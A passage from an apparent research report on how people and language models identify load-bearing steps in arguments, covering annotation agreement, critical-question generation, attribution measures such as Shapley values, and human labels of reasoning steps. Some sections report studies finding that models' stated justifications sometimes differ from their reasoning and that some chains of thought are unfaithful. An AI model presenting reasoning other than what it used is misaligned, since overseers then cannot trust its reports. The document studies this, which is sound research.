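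Both kappas are good for a task this difficult, but each is based on about 52 arguments. Only one annotator classified most of the other arguments, so the 97% figure shows that someone could find a scheme for nearly every argument, but not that a second person would choose the same one. The annotators disagreed about Clinton's proposal to raise taxes on the wealthy so that they pay their fair share. One classified it as practical reasoning towards a goal, and the other as an argument from values. The first reading leads an analyst to ask whether the tax would achieve the goal, and the second whether fairness should take priority.

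The length of the list of schemes matters too. In an earlier study, Hansen and Walton sorted 256 arguments from a 2011 provincial election in Ontario using only 14 schemes and a category for arguments that fitted none. In the Clinton–Trump debate, the 14 most common schemes cover about 82% of the arguments, so even the best 14 schemes would have left nearly a fifth unclassified. The Ontario coders, two of whom were experts in argumentation, also had trouble because key terms in the schemes were open to interpretation.

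Agreement can be much worse when annotators must find the arguments as well as classify them. Lindahl and colleagues gave two linguistics students 30 Swedish newspaper editorials from 1973 and asked them to mark the arguments and choose among 30 schemes. One found 345 arguments and the other 195. Their conclusions had an overlap score of 0.26, where 1 means complete overlap. They chose the same conclusion 71 times but assigned the same scheme in only nine of those cases.

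They differed just as much over what the texts left out. One student supplied 42 missing premises and 53 missing conclusions, while the other supplied 16 missing premises and one missing conclusion. Some of the difference arose because the first student often recorded each premise as a separate argument. The students also had to find the arguments themselves, with little instruction and no decision key, and any of these could have contributed to the low agreement. Visser and colleagues cite a project using another set of schemes, in which annotators reached a kappa of only 0.1 with minimal training and 0.307 after further training with better guidelines.

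### How often people find the same gap

Pastor and Oostdijk's collection tests more directly whether people notice missing premises. It contains 1,482 tweets about COVID-19 and immigration. Annotators decided whether the argument in each tweet lacked a premise, lacked a conclusion, or was not an enthymeme.

Three annotators developed the guidelines on four sets of about 40 tweets each. Their agreement on whether a tweet's argument was missing anything rose from an alpha of 0.018 in the first set to 0.454 in the third. Before the second set, Pastor and Oostdijk began requiring the annotators to write each premise and conclusion in its own slot, and to name the scheme or write it out. Before the third, Pastor and Oostdijk defined more precisely which political claims counted. Agreement rose more sharply after the second change, so narrowing the topic may have helped more than the schemes did,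 though it's hard to be sure with sets this small.

In the fourth set, alpha fell to 0.310. Pastor and Oostdijk attribute this to one annotator, whose work deteriorated in streaks, especially towards the end of a set, and they left this person out of the main project. This explanation doesn't fit the fourth set very well, because that annotator agreed well with one of the other two (kappa 0.746), so most of the disagreement must have involved the third annotator.

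Five annotators then labelled the full collection, with at least three labelling each tweet. Alpha was 0.516 on whether anything was missing, and 0.453 when they also had to distinguish missing premises from missing conclusions. On this three-way choice, alpha ranged from 0.218 to 0.753 between batches. Pastor and Oostdijk attribute the range mainly to who was in each team. Team membership can't explain all of it, because alpha for one team of three ranged from 0.324 to 0.544 across batches. Tiredness may also have contributed, since annotators reported that their work got noticeably worse after two hours in a day.

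These figures also overstate agreement about the missing premises, because two people can agree that a premise is missing and supply different ones. One tweet expressed outrage that officials had used false data to recommend COVID-19 vaccines for children. One annotator supplied the premise that using false data in this way is an outrage and calls for action. Another supplied the premise that manipulating data and suppressing scrutiny serves an agenda of control. A third saw no enthymeme. A critic would need quite different evidence to challenge the first premise than to challenge the second, but the agreement coefficient counts the two annotations as a match.

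About a third of the tweets (502) received an enthymeme label, and 439 of those lacked a premise. The guidelines counted only missing claims that take a political stance, so this isn't an estimate of how often people leave premises out. A neutral premise such as "paint cannot be older than its pigment" would not have qualified, even if the argument needed it.

Programs can already help find possible enthymemes, which are arguments with an unstated premise. The best program Pastor and Oostdijk trained detected 71% of the enthymemes in a test set of 149 tweets, but only 54% of the tweets it flagged were enthymemes. A person still had to supply the missing premise.

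### Language models as critics

A language model can draft critical questions for an analyst. To measure how well models do this, Calvo Figueras and Agerri collected 220 passages from debates and online discussions and 4,976 questions about them. Some questions came from Walton's templates and others from a language model. Journalists and fact-checkers marked a question as useful if its answer could challenge one of the arguments in the text. They judged 61% of the questions useful. In the last round of preparing the guidelines, two annotators agreed with a kappa of 0.54.

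Calvo Figueras and Agerri then asked 11 models for three questions about each of 34 test passages. The best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, averaged 56.65% useful questions across three automatic scoring methods. These scores are probably a little low, because a question counted as a failure if it didn't match one that people had already labelled. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the results are a poor guide to what current models can do.

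Calvo Figueras and Agerri found weaknesses that are still worth checking for. About half the questions from two of the models followed one of two formulas, such as asking what evidence the speaker gives for a claim. Models were also poor at judging whether questions were useful. Without reference questions for comparison, their agreement with people never exceeded a kappa of 0.1.

Thirteen entries competed on the same test passages in a shared task on generating critical questions. *Overview of the Critical Questions Generation Shared Task* (Calvo Figueras, Bengoetxea and colleagues, 2025) reports a best accuracy of 67.6%. Three of the top four teams gave their systems information about the argument schemes, which suggests that schemes help, although the systems also differed in other ways. The overview says the two highest-ranking teams used proprietary models, but *ELLIS Alicante at CQs-Gen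 2025* (Favero, Frases and colleagues, 2025) reports that its team came first with two small open models, one to write questions and one to select the best.

A question can be useful in this sense without testing a load-bearing step. "Has this dealer sold genuine pictures too?" could challenge step 5, but the case against buying would hold whatever the answer. An analyst still has to identify the premise each question tests and work out how removing it would affect the conclusion.

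### Questioning a model's moral arguments

Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert (2026), in *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis*, turned critical questions on the models themselves. They gave nine models 200 moral dilemmas that have no clearly right answer and proceeded in four phases:

1. The model gave a verdict. The researchers separated the reasoning before it from the justification that the model presented to the reader.
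2. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, identified the main scheme in each text, usually from a list of 13, and adapted that scheme's critical questions to the dilemma.
3. The first model answered the questions.
4. Two judges, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, scored the answers. They asked whether the claims were acceptable, whether they were relevant, and whether they gave enough reason for the conclusion. They also scored the defence as a whole.

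A defence failed if it received the lowest score on any of these criteria. Of 6,778 scored defences, 18.2% failed. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which failed 54.8% of the time, and Llama 3.3, which failed 50.6% of the time, accounted for about two-thirds of the failures. GPT-5.4 failed only 1.0%. Llama's result is partly an artefact, because it often didn't follow the required answer format and the researchers' software then mixed up its reasoning and justification. Claude judged its own defences, but GPT-5.4 judged them insufficient about as often.

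For 89.6% of defences, the judges agreed on whether any criterion had failed. If each judge failed about 18% of the defences, the chance-corrected agreement is about 0.65. Human reviewers settled the disagreements.

Most failures came from giving too little reason for a claim, and few came from irrelevance or false claims. Defences with weak grounds were about as long as those with strong grounds but used more words such as "might" and "perhaps". Only 144 defences, or 2.1%, contradicted or abandoned the original argument. More often, the model kept its verdict and qualified a claim in response to a critical question.

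A failed answer is evidence that the model did not adequately defend a premise when asked about it. It doesn't show that the premise is false or the verdict wrong. It may not even reflect badly on the model because, as Henselmans and colleagues acknowledge, the scoring doesn't distinguish a justified qualification from an evasive one. If nobody has checked whether the blue is original, an adviser who says "probably, but a restorer might have added it" gives a weaker defence than one who insists that it is, but a more honest answer.

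The study also compared the scheme in a model's reasoning with the scheme in its justification. Depending on the model, the two matched in 58% to 80% of dilemmas. Arguments from consequences were about twice as common in the justifications as in the reasoning. The mismatches could mean that models often present a different argument from the one they used, but some may be classification errors. A single model identified all the schemes, and the study doesn't report how consistent it was. People find some of these schemes hard to tell apart, as the disagreement over Clinton's tax proposal shows. The researchers also had only the providers' summaries of Claude's and Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning, and they couldn't read GPT-5.4's reasoning at all.

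A model can reach its verdict on other grounds and then defend the premises well, so passing doesn't show that it relied on them. To test whether the verdict depended on a premise, the researchers would have had to change that premise and ask for the verdict again.

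## Measuring how much a step adds to the argument

An analyst can measure how much a step adds to a conclusion by changing the step and judging the conclusion again. The result depends on how the analyst changes the step and on whether other steps can provide the same support.

Both effects are easier to see with numbers. Suppose that before hearing any evidence, the museum thinks the picture is four times as likely to date from the 1650s as to be later. The odds that it is later are then 1 to 4, or 0.25. Each line of evidence multiplies these odds by its *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the picture is later than if it dates from the 1650s. The ratios here are invented:

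- 9 for the specialist's verdict (step 2)
- 200 for the Prussian blue beneath the oldest varnish (steps 3 and 4 together)
- 1.5 for the dealer's earlier copy (step 5)

If the three lines are independent, the odds given all of them are 0.25 × 9 × 200 × 1.5 = 675. The museum will accept that the picture is later if the odds are at least 3, a probability of 75%.

### Deleting, suspending or denying a step

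An analyst can delete a step, treat it as unknown, or suppose that it is false. Walton used the last two to decide whether premises are linked, but all three can also be used to measure how much a step matters. The table below shows the results of all three for each half of the pigment evidence. It uses two more invented ratios, 2 for Prussian blue in an unknown position and 1/2 for a blue that painters commonly used in the 1650s.

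| Change | Odds after changing step 3 (the blue is Prussian blue) | Odds after changing step 4 (the blue is beneath the oldest varnish) |
|---|---|---|
| Delete it | 3.4 | 675 |
| Treat it as unknown | 3.4 | 6.75 |
| Suppose it false | 1.7 | 3.4 |

Deleting step 4 doesn't change the odds because readers tend to assume the blue is original, but the odds fall a hundredfold once readers know that its position is an open question.

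Of the six changes, only supposing that step 3 is false brings the odds below 3. This takes away a reason for the conclusion and also adds evidence against it. If the blue isn't Prussian blue, it must be something else, and an older pigment is mild evidence that the picture really is from the 1650s.

A denial can also be ambiguous. "A specialist judged it a later work" is false if no specialist saw the picture, which leaves the odds at 75. It is also false if a specialist judged the picture to be from the 1650s, and that judgment might have a likelihood ratio of 1/9, which would reduce the odds to about 8.

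The best way to change a step depends on the purpose. Treating the step as unknown suits an analyst deciding which claims to verify, because the analyst does not yet know whether it is true. Deleting it suits an editor who wants to shorten the text, and supposing it false suits someone planning for the worst.

### Negation tests in law

Lawyers have used a version of the third change for more than a century. A court's decision binds later courts only on the propositions of law that it rests on, which lawyers call its *ratio decidendi*. Anything else the judges say about the law is *obiter dictum*, which later courts may follow or ignore. Eugene Wambaugh, in *The study of cases*, a textbook whose second edition appeared in 1894, gave students a test for telling the two apart:

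1. State the proposition of law carefully.
2. Insert a word that reverses its meaning.
3. Ask whether the court could have reached the same decision if it had believed the reversed proposition.

A case is not a precedent for a proposition if the court could have reached the same decision while believing the opposite. Suppose a court refuses to enforce a contract because the buyer was a minor, and remarks that the price was fair. The remark isn't binding, because the court would still have refused if it had thought the price unfair. But if it had thought that minors' contracts are enforceable, it would have had no reason to refuse.

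The test fails when a court gives two grounds that are each sufficient. Suppose the court also holds that the contract is void because it wasn't in writing. Reversing either the rule about minors or the rule about writing no longer changes the decision, because the other rule still makes the contract void. The test therefore implies that the case is a precedent for neither rule, although the court relied on both. English courts don't accept this result. In *Jacobs v London County Council* (1950), the House of Lords held that a judge's reason doesn't become obiter just because the judge gave another reason.

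The test can also pass a rule broader than the case needs. In the version with one ground, a student might state the rule as "Contracts with anyone under 25 are unenforceable." If the court had believed the reverse, it would have enforced this contract, so the broader rule passes. Judges make this worse by phrasing the same rule in several ways in one opinion, which leaves the student to choose which wording to reverse.

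People who prepare for the Law School Admission Test, which American law schools use to select students, learn a similar method. Some of its questions present a short argument and ask which of five statements the argument depends on. The student negates each option and looks for the one whose negation ruins the argument. If the argument were steps 3, 4 and 6 of the adviser's note, two of the options might be:

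- No restorer has ever worked on the picture.
- The blue beneath the oldest varnish belongs to the original picture.

If the first is false, a restorer has worked on it at some time. The argument still holds, because the restorer might only have repaired a tear. If the second is false, the argument fails, so the second is the right answer.

The student must negate an option without going to its extreme opposite. The negation of "all specialists agree" is "at least one disagrees", and a student who tests "no specialists agree" may overestimate what the argument needs. The method works well partly because the arguments in the test are short and usually have only one line of support. If the question had also included the specialist and the dealer, the conclusion could have held without the pigment evidence.

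### Load-bearing assumptions in planning

Planners also use a negation test. Around 1990, the research organisation RAND developed a method for the US Army that starts from the assumptions behind an existing plan. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) defines an assumption as important if its negation would lead to significant changes in an organisation's operations or plans. Dewar renamed these assumptions "load-bearing" in a 2002 book of the same title.

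Dewar and colleagues applied the method to a draft concept for future land warfare and found 23 assumptions, eight of them unstated. One was that the Army would fight alongside other nations' forces. The Army had spent a great deal of money and effort preparing for this, but the assumption failed the test because the Army's operations would stay the same if it fought alone. Another assumption, that American long-range weapons would be effective, passed because the concept would have been seriously undermined if they weren't. Dewar and colleagues print nine of the assumptions as examples and conclude that arguably only the unstated ones among them were important. This is a judgment about one plan, but it gives analysts a reason to look for unstated premises before testing anything.

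The method also separates how much a plan depends on an assumption from how likely the assumption is to fail. In one of Dewar's examples, someone plans a romantic dinner, which can't work unless the other person is free. The assumption that they are free is therefore load-bearing. It is vulnerable if this is a first date but fairly safe if the dinner is for a spouse's birthday. An analyst checking an argument with limited time should start with the steps that are both load-bearing and doubtful.

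Deciding what counts as a "significant" change still takes judgment. Dewar and colleagues advise planners to raise the threshold if their list gets too long, and they accept that there is no absolute measure of importance. There is also little direct evidence that the method works because, as Dewar acknowledges, the surprises a plan avoided are hard to count.

### When no single removal changes the verdict

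The adviser's note has the same problem as a judgment with two sufficient grounds. The table shows the odds for every combination of the three lines of evidence.

| Evidence | Odds that the picture is later | Accept? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | No |
| Dealer | 0.375 | No |
| Specialist | 2.25 | No |
| Specialist and dealer | 3.375 | Yes |
| Pigment | 50 | Yes |
| Pigment and dealer | 75 | Yes |
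| Pigment and specialist | 450 | Yes |
| All three | 675 | Yes |

Because the lines are redundant, removing any one from the full case leaves odds of at least 3.375 and doesn't change the verdict. The change in the odds is more informative, because they fall by a factor of 200 without the pigment line but only by a third without the dealer line.

Trimming the argument doesn't solve the problem, because the result depends on what the analyst removes first. *Evaluating Premise Relations* (Stevens, 2012) describes a condition Vorobej sets for a good argument, that no premises can be removed without losing support. If "support" means the verdict, two trimmed versions of the adviser's note meet this condition, one with only the pigment and one with only the specialist and the dealer.

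### Sharing the verdict with Shapley values

The *Shapley value* avoids this dependence on order by averaging each line of evidence's contribution over every possible order. It comes from game theory, where it divides what a group earns among its members. Here the members are the lines of evidence, and the group earns 1 if the museum accepts the conclusion and 0 if it doesn't.

For n lines of evidence, the value of line i is

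φ(i) = Σ [ |C|! × (n − |C| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(C with i) − v(C) ]

The sum runs over every combination C of the other lines, |C| is the number of lines in C, and v is the value of a combination. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the lines in C come before i. The second is the change in value when i is added to C.

With three lines there are six orders. In each one, the credit goes to the line that first brings the odds to 3 or more:

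| Order of arrival | Line that changes the verdict |
|---|---|
| Pigment, specialist, dealer | Pigment |
| Pigment, dealer, specialist | Pigment |
| Specialist, pigment, dealer | Pigment |
| Dealer, pigment, specialist | Pigment |
| Specialist, dealer, pigment | Dealer |
| Dealer, specialist, pigment | Specialist |

The pigment therefore gets 4/6, or 2/3, and the specialist and the dealer get 1/6 each. Unlike single removals, these scores show that all three lines can affect the verdict and that the pigment matters most, because it can support the conclusion alone.

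The specialist and the dealer get equal shares, even though their likelihood ratios are 9 and 1.5, because without the pigment the museum needs both of them to reach the threshold. Applying the Shapley value to the log odds instead gives the pigment 67% of the total change, the specialist 28% and the dealer 5%. Independent evidence is additive on that scale, so each item's contribution depends only on its own likelihood ratio, and there is no threshold to choose.

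The shares also depend on how the analyst groups linked premises. The calculation above treats steps 3 and 4 as one line. If the analyst enters them separately, and neither supports the conclusion without the other, the museum accepts the conclusion if it has both step 3 and step 4, or both the specialist and the dealer. All four steps then play identical roles, so each gets 1/4. The pigment evidence's share falls from 2/3 to 1/2, and the dealer's record now looks as important as the Prussian blue, although the evidence is the same.

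*Set Contribution Functions for Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation and their Principles* (Naudot, Brännström and colleagues, 2025) extends several such measures to groups of arguments. In one of its examples, each of two arguments counts against a conclusion when measured by removing it alone, but the pair counts in favour of it. An analyst should therefore score linked premises as a group before scoring them one by one.

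Small changes to invented numbers can matter just as much. If the dealer's ratio were 1.3 instead of 1.5, the odds without the pigment would be 2.9, and the pigment would get all the credit. If the museum accepted odds of 2, the specialist alone would be enough, so the pigment and the specialist would each get half the credit.

The calculation also assumes that the specialist's judgment is independent of the pigment. If the specialist had relied on the pigment, the ratio of 9 would double-count some of the evidence, and discrediting the pigment would leave odds of only 0.375.

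### Attribution in quantitative argumentation

Likelihood ratios are awkward to use on a map that contains both support and attack, especially when a step affects the conclusion by several routes. *Quantitative bipolar argumentation* was designed for such maps. Each step starts with a weight from 0 to 1, which *Contribution Functions for Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Graphs* (Kampik, Potyka and colleagues, 2024) describes as the step's initial credibility or importance. An update rule then gives each step a final strength that accounts for its supporters and attackers.

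One common rule is DF-QuAD. It starts with the steps that nothing supports or attacks, whose final strength is just their initial weight. For any other step with initial weight w, it first combines the final strengths of the supporters into S and those of the attackers into A:

S = 1 − the product of (1 − strength) over all supporters

A = 1 − the product of (1 − strength) over all attackers

Both are 0 if there are no such steps. The final strength is then

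w + (1 − w) × (S − A), if S is at least as large as A

w − w × (A − S), if A is larger

Net support therefore moves the step part of the way towards 1, and net attack moves it part of the way towards 0.

In the adviser's note, step 6 starts at 0.2, the probability that matches odds of 1 to 4. For a fair comparison, we can set the weights for the three lines of evidence so that each line alone gives the same result as before. The weights are then 0.615 for the specialist, 0.975 for the pigment and 0.091 for the dealer. With all three, S is about 0.991, and the final strength is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.991, or 0.993.

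Without the pigment, the final strength is 0.72, which is below the museum's threshold of 0.75, so removing the pigment now changes the verdict. Multiplying the odds left a probability of 0.77, which is above the threshold. The two methods agree on each line separately but combine the lines differently, so the choice of update rule can decide whether a step counts as load-bearing.

Kampik and colleagues compare several ways to measure what a step contributes to the final strength of a conclusion, including these three:

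- *Removal* is the fall in the conclusion's strength when someone deletes the step.
- The *gradient* is the rate at which the conclusion's strength changes when the step's initial weight changes slightly.
- The *Shapley value* is the step's average contribution over all orders, as above, but measured on the conclusion's strength instead of the verdict.

In the museum example they give:

| Evidence | Removal | Gradient | Shapley value |
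|---|---|---|---|
| Pigment | 0.273 | 0.280 | 0.519 |
| Specialist | 0.011 | 0.018 | 0.244 |
| Dealer | 0.001 | 0.008 | 0.029 |

Removal, the gradient and the Shapley value all rank the evidence in the same order but differ greatly on the specialist. Removal and the gradient give the specialist almost nothing because the pigment has already brought the conclusion close to certainty. The Shapley value gives the specialist more because it also counts the cases where the pigment is missing. The Shapley scores add up to 0.793, the full rise in the conclusion's probability from 0.2 to 0.993, while the removal scores add up to only 0.285.

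In more complicated maps, the measures can differ on whether a step helps at all. Kampik and colleagues set out principles that a measure might satisfy and tested them with five update rules. For three of the principles, the results were the same with every rule. "No" means that a measure breaks the principle in some maps.

| Principle | Removal | Gradient | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| The scores add up to the total change in the conclusion | No | No | Yes |
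| A positive score means that deleting the step would weaken the conclusion | Yes | No | No |
| A positive score means that giving the step slightly more weight would strengthen the conclusion | No | Yes | No |

The second and third principles can contradict each other. In one example, a step feeds into a supporter of the conclusion and also into two attackers. Deleting the step raises the conclusion's strength from about 0.37 to 0.5, so the step seems to count against the conclusion. But giving the step slightly more weight also raises the conclusion's strength, which seems to count in its favour, so no single score can have the right sign for both principles.

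Redundancy causes a simpler failure. If two attackers each have full strength, DF-QuAD reduces the conclusion's strength to 0, as it would with either attacker alone. Removal and the gradient therefore both give each attacker a score of 0, so neither appears to have contributed to the drop. The Shapley value attributes half of the drop to each attacker.

Yin, Potyka and Toni (2023), in *Argument Attribution Explanations in Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Frameworks*, show when the gradient is safer to use. Under DF-QuAD, if only one path connects a step to the conclusion, the gradient multiplied by the step's weight equals the fall in the conclusion's strength from setting that weight to 0. If nothing supports the step, deleting it has the same effect, but a step with supporters can keep some strength at a weight of 0. With several paths, the equality can fail. The gradient is quick to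 calculate, while calculating an exact Shapley value requires evaluating every combination of steps.

The choice of measure again depends on the question. Removal shows the effect of a witness withdrawing a statement, and the gradient shows the effect of slightly more or less confidence in it. The Shapley value is better for dividing credit among reasons that overlap. A physician choosing between two diagnoses may instead want to know why one is stronger than the other. Yin, Potyka and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Explanations in Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Frameworks*, adapt all three measures to explain such differences.

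### Where the weights could come from

None of these measures can correct bad weights. Yin, Potyka and Toni apply the gradient to a tweet reporting that up to 20 people were hostages in a Sydney café. Seven replies support or attack the tweet or one another, and every message starts with a weight of 0.5. The tweet's final strength is 0.59, above the 0.5 threshold for true news. The reply with the largest positive score is "yeah terrible", which contains no evidence. Setting its weight to 0 lowers the tweet's strength to 0.41, so the verdict depends on this reply. The measure works as designed, but the equal starting weights give an expression of sympathy the same weight as testimony.

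Their second example takes its weights from film critics' reviews. Criticism of one film's writing has a weight of only 0.02, and removing it would raise the film's score by 0.004. Yet it has the largest gradient of any feature, because a small increase in its weight would lower the score more than the same increase in any other weight would raise it. An analyst who used the gradient to measure present importance would think the writing mattered most.

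Records of past cases are a better source where they exist. If the specialist has called 90% of later pictures "later", but has also called 10% of pictures from the 1650s "later", the likelihood ratio is 90/10, or 9. Laboratories can estimate error rates for a pigment test in the same way. Most arguments in law, policy and ethics have no such record, so the weights must come from people's judgments or a language model's ratings. It is safer to give these weights as ranges and repeat the calculation at both ends.

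An analyst can also work backwards from the verdict. To raise the museum's odds from 0.25 to 3, the evidence has to multiply them by 12. The specialist's and the dealer's evidence together multiplies them by 13.5, so the case still succeeds without the pigment, but only just. A curator who can't say whether the specialist's ratio is 9 or 7 may still be able to judge whether the two together multiply the odds by at least 12.

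## Collecting human judgments and measuring agreement

In most informal arguments, researchers can check a calculated weight only against the judgment of informed readers, whose answers depend on how the question is worded. There are at least four ways to ask readers which steps of the museum adviser's note are load-bearing.

| Method | What the annotator does | What the researcher has to assume |
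|---|---|---|
| Direct rating | Scores each step's importance, for example from 1 to 5 | Annotators mean the same thing by "important" |
| Falsity question | Answers "Would you still accept the conclusion if this were false?" | The annotator accepts the conclusion because of the text, and no other step could do the same work |
| Ranking | Puts the steps in order of importance | Steps have an importance of their own, apart from the steps around them |
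| Graph | Draws the support links, from which the researcher computes what the conclusion depends on | The links are right, and so is the rule for combining them |

Direct rating is the cheapest method, but annotators often apply different thresholds. *How2Everything* (2026), a project on evaluating how-to instructions, asked people to list "critical" failures. In early pilots, many annotators either flagged every difference from a reference version or missed indisputable failures because the text read smoothly. Inter-annotator agreement (alpha) was only 0.273, so the researchers added new training materials and more examples of borderline cases.

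The falsity question gives annotators a clearer task, but when reasons are redundant, as in the adviser's note, a careful annotator might mark nothing. So the researcher also has to ask about combinations of reasons, such as the pigment and the specialist together.

Rankings have no common scale, so the top step of one argument may settle the matter while the top step of another is only the best of a weak set. Schmidt, Crisostomi and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences*, met the same problem when they had language models rank search results. They solved it by adding five yes/no criteria, most of them harder to meet than the one before. For steps in an argument, the criteria might run from "Does this bear on the conclusion?" to "Would you reject the conclusion without it?"

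Drawing a graph breaks the task into small judgments about pairs of steps, which leaves less room for an annotator's overall opinion to affect the result. But annotators often draw different links, and a single missing link can disconnect a whole line of support.

Whatever the method, the question should be about the argument, not the model that wrote it. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, showed 80 people passages of model reasoning about easy mathematics problems. For each passage, participants chose which of four earlier sentences would, if removed, change a later sentence. They were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. In one passage, the later sentence was "Each sprint is 60 meters." An earlier sentence gave the same distance, but the one whose removal changed the later sentence was "Hmm, let me break this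 down step by step," which readers could not have worked out from the meaning of the text.

### How prior belief affects the answers

People tend to judge an argument more favourably when they already believe its conclusion, which psychologists call belief bias. A believer may therefore rate weak steps highly. They may also answer the falsity question by saying that no step matters, because they would accept the conclusion anyway.

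The invented likelihood ratios for the adviser's note show how large the second effect can be. Suppose four readers agree on the strength of the evidence (9 for the specialist, 200 for the pigment and 1.5 for the dealer), and each accepts that the picture is later when the odds of that are at least 3 to 1. They differ only in what they believed before reading. To keep the example simple, we withdraw each line of evidence rather than reversing it.

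| Odds before reading | Odds after the whole note | Without the pigment | Without the specialist | Without the dealer | Lines the reader marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10,800 | 54 | 1,200 | 7,200 | None |
| 0.25 | 675 | 3.4 | 75 | 450 | None |
| 0.005 | 13.5 | 0.07 | 1.5 | 9 | Pigment and specialist |
| 0.001 | 2.7 | 0.01 | 0.3 | 1.8 | None |

The first and fourth readers both mark nothing, the first because they needed no evidence and the fourth because no amount of evidence was enough. An agreement coefficient would count these two as agreeing with each other and disagreeing with the third reader, although all four weigh the evidence in the same way.

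A researcher can reduce this problem by recording what annotators believe before they read, or by giving everyone the same starting point ("Suppose you thought it four times as likely that the picture was from the 1650s"). Asking how far confidence would fall is better than asking for a verdict, but measuring the fall in percentage points can still mislead. Without the pigment, the first reader's probability falls by about two points and the second's by 23, even though both readers' odds fall by a factor of 200.

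Another option is to randomly assign readers to see either the full note or a version without the pigment, then compare the two groups' confidence in the conclusion. Prior beliefs should be similar in the two groups on average, and nobody has to imagine not knowing something they have just read, but every deletion needs a new group of readers.

### When few steps are load-bearing

Load-bearing steps are often a small minority, so raw agreement overstates how well annotators agree on which steps are load-bearing. If two annotators each mark 10 of 100 steps as load-bearing, and five of those are the same, they agree on 90% of the steps even though each marked only half of the steps the other did.

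| | B marks it | B doesn't mark it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A marks it | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| A doesn't mark it | 5 | 85 | 90 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

They agree on 90 steps out of 100. By chance they would agree on 82% (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9), so kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44. Agreement on the positive label is the number of shared marks as a proportion of all marks:

(2 × 5) / (10 + 10) = 50%

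The equivalent figure for the negative label is 94%. Almost all the raw agreement comes from steps that neither annotator considered important, and an annotator who marked nothing would also agree with A on 90% of steps. Someone who verified only the steps A marked would miss half of the steps that B thinks the conclusion depends on.

With so few positive labels, kappa is also unstable. If the annotators had shared six steps instead of five, it would have been 0.56.

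Some researchers prefer Gwet's AC1, a coefficient that assumes less chance agreement when a label is rare. AC1 can be much higher than kappa on the same data. When Schmidt and colleagues asked annotators whether a document answered a query completely, 11.8% of the answers were yes, and kappa was 0.411 while AC1 was 0.846. In the example above, AC1 would be 0.88 even though the two annotators disagree about half the steps they mark. Agreement on the positive label, reported with the counts, is more informative than either coefficient alone.

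### Existing labels on model reasoning

In Jacovi, Bitton and colleagues (2024), in *A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, the researchers introduced REVEAL, an early collection of human labels on individual reasoning steps. Its main part has 3,360 steps from 1,002 answers by three language models that are now old. The questions cover general knowledge, sports, facts that take two steps to look up, and rough numerical estimates. Five annotators judged each item on three points:

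- *Relevance:* whether the step helps to answer the question.
- *Attribution:* whether a Wikipedia passage supports the facts in the step.
- *Logic:* whether the step follows from earlier ones, assuming their facts are right.

Some annotators could judge facts and others logic, because each kind of judgment can interfere with the other. If an answer gives the wrong population for Texas and therefore concludes that Texas has more people than California, the comparison still counts as logically correct.

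Agreement (alpha) was 0.49 for attribution and 0.46 for logic. In 18% of the answers, at least one step had no majority label among the five annotators. Jacovi and colleagues published those answers separately and analysed the disputes. Disputed logic steps most often involved calculations or units, and annotators disagreed about relevance in 23% of them.

Relevance is the label closest to the idea of a load-bearing step, but annotators marked 98.6% of steps relevant. That is plausible because the answers average 3.4 steps and most of those are probably needed, but it means the label hardly distinguishes between steps. It is also the most extreme case of the rare-label problem, since every language model the researchers tested on it marked all steps relevant, which is nearly always correct but never finds an irrelevant step.

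Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025) collected faithfulness labels in *FaithCoT-Bench*. Two experts judged more than 1,000 chains of thought from four models, on questions about logic, common misconceptions, algebra and biomedicine. They considered over 300 of the chains unfaithful, and for each of these they gave a reason and identified the steps responsible.

Shen and colleagues report kappas from 0.81 to 0.97 across the four domains, far above the figures for REVEAL. But these are final figures, reported after the experts had discussed their disagreements and discarded the cases they couldn't resolve, so the figures don't show how often two people working alone would agree.

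The experts also saw only the text, so Jacovi and Goldberg's objection to judging faithfulness by reading applies. In one chain, the model reasons that "coma" comes from a Greek word for deep sleep, that English kept this meaning, and that the word therefore never stood for a longer phrase. The experts labeled three of these steps as overturning earlier reasoning without explanation. Many readers would find this short argument coherent, and neither reading shows how the model reached its answer.

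Other collections label what a step does. For *MR-Align* (2025), two doctoral students sorted 775 steps from answers to factual questions into 15 functions. They reached a kappa of 0.508 when their labels had to match exactly. *AlphaDiana* (2026) reports a mean kappa of 0.470 between pairs of people using six categories. For *GRACE* (2026), annotators judged whether each step was faithful to a source text. This report uses "faithful" in a different sense elsewhere.

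People agree much more when they label an outcome they can see. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) altered one step in a model's reasoning and let the model continue. Two annotators classified 500 continuations by whether the model ignored the error, corrected it or followed it to a wrong answer, with a kappa of 0.93. The annotators were reporting what the model wrote next, which is easier than judging what a conclusion depends on.

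None of these collections labels load-bearing steps directly. The ratings that Tutek and colleagues gathered for 100 cases come closer, but they measure how well a step supports the answer, not whether the answer has other support.

### Pooling several annotators

Averaging several people's ratings cancels some of their individual errors. In the study by Schmidt and colleagues, 46 annotators graded how useful documents were for search queries, with about three grades per document. Alpha was 0.571 for single annotators and 0.802 for panel means.

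The Spearman–Brown formula predicts an increase of this size. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* (2026) gives it in this form, where ρ is the reliability of one rater and K is the number of raters:

reliability of the mean = Kρ / (1 + (K − 1)ρ)

With ρ = 0.571 and K = 3, the result is 0.80. If ρ were only 0.45 for single raters of load-bearing steps, a panel would need five people to reach 0.80.

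The higher figure means that a second panel of the same size would probably produce similar averages, not that people agree more. The formula also treats raters as interchangeable. Suppose three conservators rate step 4 of the adviser's note at 5, because they know restorers often added blue, and three rate it at 1, because they take the blue to be original. The mean is 3, a rating nobody gave. Pooling also doesn't remove a bias that everyone shares. If the whole panel already believes the picture is later, a bigger panel will only measure the effect of that belief more precisely.

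### Language models as annotators

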